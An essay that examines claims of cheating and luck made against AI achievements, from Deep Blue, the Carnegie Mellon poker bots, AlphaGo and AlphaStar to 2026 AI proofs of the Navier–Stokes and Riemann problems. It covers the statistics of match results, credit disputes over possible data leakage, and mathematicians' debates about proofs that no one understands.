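People openly helped Deep Blue. The two sides had agreed that humans could decide about draws, because the program would otherwise have played on for hours in positions that any grandmaster knows are drawn. Grandmasters had also worked on its opening book, a stored list of replies for the opening moves. This probably mattered in game six, which Kasparov lost in only 19 moves. He says he deliberately allowed a knight sacrifice because he expected a computer not to play it, since computers didn't give up a piece without a concrete gain. Deep Blue played the sacrifice at once, and he concluded that the move was already in its book. So a person may well have chosen the most damaging move of the match, but before the game, as human players also do when they prepare with their coaches.

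A better complaint is that IBM's team could study Kasparov's whole career, while he could not study the new machine's games before the match. This was a real disadvantage, but it is separate from the charge that a grandmaster secretly helped the machine.

Kasparov's view softened slowly. In 2005 he told Harvard Business Review that IBM had "committed a crime against science". In a podcast interview with Sam Harris in late 2016, he said he had changed his mind while writing a book about the match. After going over the games with modern programs, he had more respect for the Deep Blue team and a lower opinion of how both he and the machine had played.

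### Six games is a small sample

Luck is harder to rule out than cheating in this match. If Kasparov had found the draw in game two and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

If two equally strong players draw half their games, as happened in this match (three of six), and each win a quarter, then each has about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. They tie about 23% of the time. A one-point win is therefore almost no evidence about which player is stronger. The result did show that a machine could now compete with the world champion over a whole match, which people had doubted for decades. Showing that machines had overtaken the best humans took many later games, in which ordinary computers beat grandmasters.

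### How "brute force" became the standard dismissal

Deep Blue had roughly 500 processors searching through possible continuations, and tables that gave the exact result of every position with five or fewer pieces. It scored the positions where the search stopped using about 8,000 patterns that the engineers had built into its chips. Campbell and his colleagues decided how much each pattern should count in each situation. Benjamin came in every day to play the machine and reported moves that looked stupid to him. Campbell then had to work out whether the fault lay in the search, the scoring or Benjamin's judgement. He told the Computer History Museum that this slow and painful process took the vast majority of his time.

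Campbell described Deep Blue as "a brute force style program", though not strictly brute force, since deciding which lines to search more deeply takes chess knowledge. Programmers had used the term with some pride. In the 1970s, David Slate and Larry Atkin found that their own carefully designed program lost to one that simply searched everything it could, and other programmers then took the same approach. Campbell says that even then, one could call this a step back for researchers who wanted to imitate human thought.

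After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people usually explained the result away as brute force. Kasparov later wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. Greengard called the victory a red herring for artificial intelligence, because the machine had not needed to think like a person. "Chess Isn't Tough Enough", a paper Selmer Bringsjord and Adam Lally presented at a 1997 workshop on the match, proposed better games for such contests.

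The charge of brute force is about half right as a description of Deep Blue. The machine examined positions far less selectively than Kasparov did, but it would have been useless without its 8,000 patterns. The charge did worse as a prediction that the method would soon reach its limit. Campbell recalled that people looking at the rising ratings of chess programs expected them to level off at around 2200, the level of a master. When programs passed that, people moved the expected limit to 2400, and then to 2500. By 2014 a program on a smartphone could outplay Deep Blue.

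The charge was correct as a claim about general intelligence, and Campbell agreed with it. He pointed out that if someone slightly changed how a pawn moves, a grandmaster would adapt, but Deep Blue would stop working until engineers reprogrammed it and perhaps built new chips.

### Claudico, and how much luck fits into 80,000 hands

In 2015 the people claiming luck were on the machine's side. Claudico, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, played four leading professionals at a casino in Pittsburgh. The game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips. Each professional played 20,000 hands. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, gives the result: the humans finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. (A big blind is the larger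 of the two forced bets that open each hand, here 100 chips.)

Tuomas Sandholm, who led the project, insisted that the poker match between the bot and the professionals was really a draw because the result was "not statistically significant". Doug Polk, one of the professionals, smiled and shook his head, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015). Carnegie Mellon University announced a "statistical tie".

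Whether that is fair depends on how much the result of a match varies through luck alone. Let s be the standard deviation of one hand, roughly how far a typical result lies from the average. If the hands are independent, their variances add up, so the total over n hands has a variance of n × s² and a standard deviation of s × √n. Dividing by n gives the standard error of the average result per hand:

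standard error = s / √n

To halve the error, then, you need four times as many hands. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, measured s at about 13 big blinds in simulated games where the players had half as many chips as in the Pittsburgh matches. A value of 14 fits the significance levels that researchers reported for both Claudico and its successor, Libratus, and it gives these figures, in big blinds per 100 hands:

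| Hands played | Standard error | 95% margin | Actual result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 25.6 | ±50 | |
| 20,000 (one professional against Claudico) | 9.9 | ±19 | |
| 80,000 (the whole Claudico match) | 4.9 | ±9.7 | humans ahead by 9.16 |
| 120,000 (the whole Libratus match) | 4.0 | ±7.9 | machine ahead by 14.7 |

Claudico's loss falls just inside the margin of error. If the two sides had been equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would have turned up about 6% of the time. This agrees with Ganzfried, who says the result was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

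The match left some room for a claim of luck, but not enough to call it a tie. The best estimate put the humans ahead by 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which is a lot in professional poker, and the data were compatible with anything from no difference to a lead of about 19. Ganzfried, who helped to build Claudico, called the match a relatively decisive win for the humans. The professionals' supporters could make the opposite mistake by reading too much into the daily results. The humans finished ahead on nine of the 13 full days, but a fair coin tossed 13 times has about a 13% chance of landing heads at least nine times.

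Even without a significance test, the hands themselves suggest that the humans were better. Claudico had worked out its strategy in advance for a simplified version of poker with only certain bet sizes. When a human bet some other amount, Claudico treated it as one of those sizes, so its count of the chips in the pot could be wrong. In one hand it put in almost 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, counted only about 7,000, and folded. This was a clear mistake, because calling would have been profitable with a 25% chance of winning, and Claudico had about a 33% chance against the cards its opponent actually held.

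### Libratus and the feeling of playing a cheat

Sandholm and his student Noam Brown scrapped Claudico and wrote a new program, Libratus. When an opponent made an unfamiliar bet late in a hand, Libratus worked out a fresh response instead of rounding the bet off. Over 20 days in January 2017, it played four professionals, two of them from the earlier match.

The organisers tried to reduce the effect of luck on the result. Carnegie Mellon University said beforehand that the professionals had agreed to play more hands than in 2015, to make a statistically significant result more likely. As in 2015, they also played in pairs, with each player receiving the cards that the computer held against the other. One of each pair sat in a separate room so that they couldn't tell each other which cards were coming. Ganzfried explains why pairing helps with an example in which one human holds a pair of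 aces against the computer's kings and wins $5,000. The human seems to have played well. But if the partner holds the kings against the computer's aces and loses $10,000, the computer has done $5,000 better with the same two hands.

Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm (2017) put the probability that luck produced this result at 0.0002, if the hands are treated as independent. They add that the hands weren't fully independent, because both sides changed their play during the match, and that the figure is only meant to give a sense of the variance. But the probability is so low that even with a moderate error in the calculation, luck would still be an unlikely explanation.

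Libratus's winning rate would have been statistically significant even over 80,000 hands instead of 120,000, because it was much larger than the rate at which Claudico had lost. The extra 40,000 hands reduced the standard error by less than a fifth.

About halfway through the poker match, Dong Kim, one of the professionals, said it felt like playing a cheater who could see his cards. Nautilus' *Computers Beat Humans at Poker. Next Up* includes the rest of this often-quoted remark: "I'm not accusing it of cheating. It was just that good." Like Kasparov, Kim felt that his opponent knew more than it should, but he didn't treat that feeling as evidence of cheating.

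During the match, people also speculated about how Libratus kept improving overnight. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports Sandholm's explanation that each evening an algorithm looked for the weaknesses the professionals had been exploiting, and a supercomputer fixed the three most important ones before morning. The professionals also studied and planned together throughout the event, which makes the overnight fixes look less like an unfair advantage.

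Kim lost less than the other three professionals, but even that may have been luck. Each played only about 30,000 hands, and *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) notes that the variance is too high to rank the four.

Researchers no longer need such long matches to answer the charge of luck. Burch and colleagues introduced a method, AIVAT, that adjusts each result for luck. If the program gets a pair of aces, AIVAT subtracts roughly what aces are worth compared with an average hand, and if the program gets poor cards, AIVAT adds something back. It makes similar corrections for the program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff. The corrections average out to zero, so they don't favour either side. In their tests, this cut the standard deviation to about a third, so by the square-root rule about a tenth as many hands give the same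 precision. With a more effective version, *PokerSkill* (2026) reports getting the same precision from 5,000 hands as from about 150,000 uncorrected ones. The saving matters when a language model is playing, since 1,000 hands can cost up to $300.

### A move that looked like a mistake

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever play at that stage. One commentator said he had thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous autumn, said it was not a human move, then called it beautiful. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and he lost the game.

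Copying doesn't explain move 37, although AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. DeepMind's researchers checked the program's estimate of the probability that a human would play there, and it was about one in 10,000. AlphaGo chose the move anyway because its search, and what it had learned from playing against itself, favoured it. Lee said in the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo* that he had thought of the program as merely a machine that calculates probabilities, and that this move changed his mind.

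It is easy to read too much into a single move, since winning a game doesn't prove that every move in it was good. In game four, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also rated as very unlikely, and AlphaGo then played badly and lost.

A strange move is poor evidence of anything until someone has analysed it. Campbell says that Deep Blue's builders often saw a move they were sure was a bug, then investigated and found that every other move would have lost. The rook move in game one against Kasparov, however, was a bug.

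The 4–1 result in Seoul left some doubt about luck, because if two players are equal, a given one will score 4–1 or better about 19% of the time. A newer version of DeepMind's program removed that doubt the following winter by winning 60 games in a row against top professionals online, although the fast pace of those games suited the machine.

### AlphaStar's hands

In January 2019 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professional players of the video game StarCraft II, each by five games to none. Players build an economy and command an army in real time, so clicking speed matters as well as planning. Many players complained that AlphaStar had won with superhuman control of its units. It also saw every visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move the camera around.

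DeepMind first answered that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional. This was true but did not answer the charge, because an average can hide short bursts. A player who makes 200 actions in a ten-second battle, a rate of 1,200 a minute, and 80 in the other 50 seconds also averages 280. Critics found such bursts in the recordings at the moments that decided the battles. Human players also waste many clicks, while nearly all of AlphaStar's actions were precise.

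The second answer was much better, because DeepMind changed the program and tested it again. In the version described in *Nature* that October, AlphaStar had to view the map through the game's camera and could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds, a limit that one of the beaten professionals had approved. It played on the public servers under anonymous accounts and ranked above 99.8% of active players with each of the game's three races.

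The critics were right that the January matches did not show that AlphaStar could outthink professionals, but they would have been wrong to conclude that it was only fast. A program with nothing except speed would have dropped a long way once limits took away most of that speed, and AlphaStar still ranked in the top 0.2% of players. Even with the limits, it could click more accurately than any human, and its ranking does not show that it could beat the world champion.

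### Counting the charges

These matches show that people made charges of cheating and luck, and what others found when they checked those charges. They don't show how often people react this way, because we remember the matches that led to a quarrel, and nobody has kept a list of those where the loser accepted the result. Even a count of the quarrels would be unreliable. A researcher working from shortened quotations would wrongly count Kim as an accuser, and might miss that a computer scientist blamed luck for a machine's defeat in 2015. To find out how common such reactions are, researchers would have to show many people the same result and record every response, including from those who see nothing wrong with it.

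## Reactions to AI results in mathematics and science

In 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, including two of the most famous. A computer could check whether the results were correct, which gave people arguing about them an advantage over people arguing about a chess match. These checks settled some disputes within a day, but they could not show where the ideas had come from or whether anyone had learned anything.

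### Navier–Stokes and the unpublished work

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the equations could produce a singularity, in which a fluid that starts out moving smoothly reaches infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. That year the mathematician Alain Connes said the seven problems were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*.

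On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that a singularity can form in a fluid described by the Navier–Stokes equations. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the work. Staff asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to disprove it. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

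Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been working privately on the same family of problems, using several AI models, including OpenAI's. By August 22 they had a Lean-checked proof of a singularity in the Euler equations, and they announced it 12 hours before OpenAI announced its result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI acknowledges that it started work on September 1 because of rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had learned which direction the pair were taking, and whether their private work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a role.

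Buckmaster's question raises the charge of cheating. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair published it. But it could not rule out that "de-identified data" (text without the names and account details of the people who wrote it) from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Removing those details leaves a mathematical argument intact, so OpenAI's caveat leaves much of Buckmaster's concern unresolved.

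Comparing the two teams' methods is not a reliable way to tell whether anything leaked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the approaches appeared to be different, but *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method to the pair's. Even a close similarity could have arisen without a leak, because both teams relied on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who add up infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the sum has a singularity. Their construction needs an outside force pushing on the fluid, and that force was too rough for the prize's rules. Both AI-assisted teams found ways to keep it smooth. Agents with a copy of the internet could have started from the same papers.

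The timing is better grounds for suspicion, because few other researchers were using this approach and OpenAI's success came within days of the rumour. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Buckmaster said there was a lot of circumstantial evidence that "they" had known more than they let on, and that "they" might mean the agents. Even so, a leak could not have supplied the whole answer, because in early September the pair had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. The agents would still have had to solve the harder one. Only OpenAI could run the best test, which would be to train the same model without any users' data and see whether it still finds the proof.

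The solution took so much computing that it is easy to call it brute force. NPR estimated from OpenAI's public prices that it cost $6 million to $10 million. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text), and the paper has 166 pages. At roughly 800 tokens a page, they wrote about a million tokens for every one in the paper.

The agents can't have found the proof by trying everything. Suppose that each step of an argument has only 20 plausible continuations. After nine steps there are 20^9, or about 500 billion, possible arguments, more than the number of tokens the agents wrote. A 166-page proof has far more than nine steps, so the agents must usually have been good at choosing what to try. The cost gives more reason to doubt that anyone else could afford to repeat the work than to doubt the achievement.

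The fluid in OpenAI's September result also needs an external force, which the official problem allows. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a proof with no external force, which Understanding AI notes is a stronger result. Anyone who had discounted OpenAI's result because of the force lost that reason within eleven weeks.

### An enzyme system and an earlier discovery

Biologists had a similar dispute in the same month. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*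 (CNN, October 2026) reported that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

These two versions of the cheating charge need different evidence. Anthropic answered the first by saying that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026). If that is accurate, Claude did not learn the finding from the Copenhagen team's conversations. This denial is firmer than OpenAI's, which allowed for an indirect route through training, but it doesn't address Mestre's second suspicion. To judge how much people steered the agents, outsiders would need the instructions that Anthropic's staff gave them, including those for searches that found nothing.

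Critics could also say that the discovery has no value because nobody knew in early October what the enzymes do. Mestre's objection partly counters this, because if another team had already found the same system, Claude's finding is less original but more likely to be real. Laboratory experiments can show what the enzymes do, but not who first thought of looking for them.

### 722 manuscripts, and the problems that the model failed to solve

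On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to 372 mathematical problems or progress on them. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*

People may dismiss a release like this as luck. Whether they are right depends on how many problems the model tried, including those it failed to solve. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), reports that it tried about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each. So it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Someone who gives it another problem of the same kind should expect it to make no progress about nine times in ten.

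That forecast is much less impressive than the number 372 makes it sound, but luck alone doesn't explain a 9% success rate on problems that mathematicians had left open.

How seriously to take the charge that some of the results are wrong depends on the paper. The Xena Project (November 2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. For those, a reader has to confirm only that the code states the right theorem. For the other 400 or so, someone has to follow the argument. Nobody can read 400 research papers in a day, so the three early withdrawals are a poor guide to how many mistakes remain. It is reasonable to discount a paper without proof code until a specialist has read it, but an error in such a paper is no reason to doubt one whose proof a computer has checked.

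Some mathematicians who disliked the release took its results very seriously. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, found 16 problems from his own area on the list. According to Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?*, he cried and woke his daughter, and said that OpenAI had "annihilated my field of research". He had signed a protest against the AI companies in September, so not everyone who signed it denies what AI can do.

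### What a computer check settled about the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any point stays close to a known estimate. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and mathematicians have since built whole areas of number theory on the assumption that it is true.

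On November 20, 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved it. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Hindustan Times reported that Claude had also written an explanation in ordinary language, but that it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge thought it inappropriate to post something so unreadable.

Nobody can read 17 million lines of code, so mathematicians relied on Lean, in which a small program called the kernel checks the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this is less circular than it sounds because the kernel, unlike an AI model, works by fixed rules. Programmers have also written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The day after Alpöge's announcement, two independent groups confirmed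 that the proof was correct.

A kernel checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. For example, mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether any odd number is perfect, meaning that it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. If someone mistakenly wrote a definition that counted the number itself among its divisors, a two-line argument would show that no number above 1 is perfect. Lean would accept the argument as valid, but the proof wouldn't answer the original question. An early report, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, noted that nobody outside Alpöge's project had yet said they had checked the statement. Within a week, Yates (2026) reported in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the checks had confirmed the statement too.

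So the Riemann hypothesis is true, however many failed attempts Claude made on the way.

The check doesn't show how much of the work Alpöge did. By his own account, he chose the approach and steered toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps that he did not yet fully understand. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared them to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Alpöge disclosed Claude's help, so it isn't cheating. It matters for deciding who gets the prize, which the Clay Institute has not yet done. Forshaw's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, pointed out that the rules predate AI.

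Human guidance matters less for judging what AI can do. Skilled mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis for 167 years without Claude, and none had published a complete proof. The guidance would be a good reason to discount Claude's ability if it had been the hard part, but Alpöge's description suggests that Claude did much of the hard part.

### Whether a proof is empty if nobody understands it

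Most critics of the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs accepted that they were correct but complained that the proofs were worth little because nobody understood them.

Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, but that it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, said mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the Riemann proof. He compared the method to strip-mining, which takes what is valuable and leaves the land barren.

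The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede make a more general argument in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. For most of history, they write, people could prove a new theorem only if they grasped the ideas that made it true, and they could then share those ideas for other mathematicians to use. A proof also let anyone with enough training check the theorem for themselves. Machine-checked proofs establish that theorems are true without providing either benefit. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that mathematicians should rethink what they want from a proof and expect one that people can understand and pass on.

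They are right that proofs used to show both that a theorem is true and why, and that Lean has separated the two. But the point about taking someone's word is weaker. A person who runs several kernels on Alpöge's code has to trust some software, but not Alpöge. Mathematicians who use the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof is spread over thousands of pages by many authors, nearly always trust their colleagues. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, similarly observes in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't fully digested.

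If everyone reserved the word "proof" for arguments that people can understand, Claude's work would need another name, but it would still show that the Riemann hypothesis is true. The objection that people can't understand it can lower our opinion of the result's value, but it gives no reason to lower our estimate of what Claude can do.

Duminil-Copin said that airdropping someone on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it, and Forshaw reports that Cheng made a similar comparison with taking a helicopter there. The comparison explains why a mathematician might feel cheated, since climbers learn something on the way up that passengers don't. But when a pilot landed a helicopter on the summit in 2005, it was a remarkable achievement for a helicopter because the air there is so thin. Someone who wants to know what helicopters can do should pay attention to that landing, and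 the same applies to AI and its results.

It is also too early to say that the proofs contain nothing a person can use. After Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first Millennium problem to be solved, other mathematicians needed about three years to work through it and write out the details. The people who dismissed the AI proofs had had only a few weeks to study them. They could still be right, since a 17-million-line proof may contain nothing useful to people, but only further study can show that.

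Some of the value of these results doesn't depend on understanding them. Yates points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and all of these became unconditional theorems when it was proved. But nearly everyone already believed the hypothesis, so learning that it was true surprised nobody. The answer to Navier–Stokes was more informative. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed the equations had a singularity.

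Other mathematicians were delighted. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, said he was thrilled, though he called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the announcement a milestone in the history of mathematics. Yates compares the Riemann proof to AlphaGo's move 37 and thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking.

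Whether he is right depends partly on whether Claude had new ideas. In March 2026 Tao told an interviewer that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure that proving it would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Tao said this before the proof, so it can serve as a fair test. If the proof contains such ideas, people who agreed with him should conclude that AI can produce them. If it only combines existing tools, they should conclude that they overestimated the problem, and they could reasonably ask for a different test of whether AI can build theories.

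The early evidence is mixed. In October, OpenAI's model had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and researchers found that it mostly used ideas people had already considered. Jonathan Keating of Oxford thought at first glance that the full proof used "completely different ingredients". Maynard said it was too early to tell.

### Were mathematicians defending their territory?

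In September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists published the protest that Duminil-Copin signed. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The medallists argue that AI companies use famous problems to show off their models, whereas mathematicians see solving a problem as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They also complain of rushed announcements and a failure to credit earlier work. More than 7,200 people signed the protest within five days.

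The medallists acknowledged the machine's ability, writing that language models could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. But an observer could suspect that they had started to praise understanding because machines were taking over the rest of their work. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* raises the possibility that they were "talking their own book", as traders do when they recommend what they already own.

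The sociologist Thomas Gieryn described this kind of behaviour in 1983 and called it boundary-work. Members of a profession describe their work in ways that separate it from a rival's, and so protect their standing, money or independence. His main example was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist. Tyndall stressed that science was practical and rested on experiment when he compared it with religion, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Both descriptions had some truth, but each time Tyndall chose the one that made his rival look worse.

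The record mostly shows that mathematicians cared as much about understanding before machines could prove theorems, which suggests that they did not start valuing it in response to AI. In 1994, decades before language models could prove anything, the Fields medallist William Thurston wrote in a well-known essay that mathematicians were not trying to meet a production quota of theorems, and that their success depended on helping people think more clearly about mathematics.

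The reception of the four-colour theorem is better evidence, because mathematicians were reacting to a machine's work. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing all possible maps to nearly 2,000 cases, which took a computer over 1,000 hours to check. No person could repeat the work by hand. Many mathematicians disliked the proof, and some wouldn't accept it. When Haken's son gave a lecture on it, the older listeners didn't trust the computer's part, while the younger ones didn't trust the hundreds of pages worked out by hand.

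Thurston thought the controversy over the four-color theorem reflected people's wish to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was. Later history supports him. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version of the proof that a proof-checking program had verified completely, which dealt with the doubts about errors, but mathematicians still regret that nobody has found a proof a person could follow from start to finish.

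Mathematicians made the argument from understanding 50 years ago about a program that nobody thought was intelligent, so they can't have invented it in 2026 to keep AI out. But they could have been doing boundary-work then too. In 1982 Frank Bonsall, a British mathematician, wrote that a solution in which a computer checks special cases does not belong to mathematics, because our own understanding is the essential part of a proof. He also complained that such solutions wasted money better spent on live mathematicians. He may have been sincere about understanding and also had an interest in making the argument.

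Some mathematicians dispute how widely the profession ever shared this priority. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees with much of the declaration but not with its ranking of understanding above problem-solving. In an essay about 25 years ago, he described a spectrum from mathematicians who value understanding as a means to solving problems, to those who value problems as a means to understanding. He thinks both temperaments are legitimate, and did not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that theirs was wrong.

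How mathematicians reward each other also counts against the medallists' position. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, points out in *Proofs and Prompts* that departments count papers and citations, and that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly argues that the economics of the field wrongly treated theorems as the real product of the work long before language models existed. The Clay Institute offers $1 million for solving a problem, but no comparable prize exists for explaining one well.

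The medallists write that solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insights, which helps to reconcile these facts. While that was so, a university that rewarded theorems also got understanding, so nobody had to decide which mattered more. AI can now produce theorems without that understanding. The medallists are therefore appealing to an old value, but they are asking the profession to put understanding ahead of theorems, which its prizes and job committees never did.

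Mathematicians are fairly consistent in holding human work to the same standard as AI work. They accepted the classification of finite simple groups but worried that only a few ageing experts understood the proof, so a team has spent decades writing a better one. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. On the same day, Conrad's former student Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad called it credible, although Masullo said it was unfit for submission. Conrad may have been kinder to his former student, but Masullo understands his argument, so his draft meets the standard Conrad set for Alpöge.

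Interests alone don't predict who took which side. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Tao appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before he signed the declaration. Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. He says the success of language models has removed one of the group's main motivations, which gave him more reason than most to belittle them, but he didn't. Nguyen, who wrote that the medallists' objections "will not age well", works for a company that sells AI, but that doesn't make him wrong.

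The earlier *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which more than 150 mathematicians backed on June 2, came closer to discounting AI's mathematical ability. According to The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities*, the signatories warned governments not to "believe the hype" about that ability, because companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate it. They also warned that AI can write plausible but wrong proofs that people struggle to check.

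They were right about the incentive and about the need for care with unchecked proofs. But less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, and the Navier–Stokes proof followed three months later. A government official who took the warning to mean that AI was not very good at mathematics would have been wrong by September. Some supporters backed the declaration for other reasons. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* reports that Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, welcomed it in June because he sees human understanding as the goal of mathematical research. He signed the medallists' protest in September for the same reason, even though AI had improved by then.

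### What early-career mathematicians stand to lose

The most detailed evidence of how the disputes affected younger mathematicians comes from *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026). The three MIT researchers surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

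Almost all the respondents answered before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on October 6, and therefore before the Riemann proof. They may have become more pessimistic since. But worried people may have been more likely to fill in the survey, in which case 70% is too high for early-career mathematicians in general. The respondents were also judging their own prospects, and nobody yet knows how many will leave.

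These people were evidently not dismissing AI. A graduate student who thought the machine had cheated or been lucky would have little reason to expect it to end their career. Graduate students are also more exposed than the medallists. Supervisors often give them open problems that are hard enough to teach them something and easy enough to finish, and hiring committees then judge them by what they have proved. If a model can solve many such problems from a single prompt, students can still learn from working on them, but committees can infer less about a student from the finished theorem.

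If the mathematics profession valued explanation more, it could hire people for making AI proofs readable, and there is plenty of that work to do. Universities would first have to change what they reward, and postdoctoral researchers whose contracts end within a year can't wait long for that.

Richard Borcherds, a Fields medallist, says AI is already better than he is at almost everything he does. He compares mathematics to chess, which people still play and study although computers overtook them long ago. The comparison is a good reason to think people will go on enjoying mathematics, but it is less comforting to the survey's respondents, who were worried about jobs, because very few people earn a living from chess.

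## Audits that show when the charge of cheating is true

Anyone can check a Lean proof without trusting the company whose model wrote it. Most evidence of what AI can do is harder to check, because it consists of benchmark scores that developers often measure and announce themselves. Some of those scores were too high, and auditors have found ways to identify them and estimate the error.

### How auditors find leaked answers

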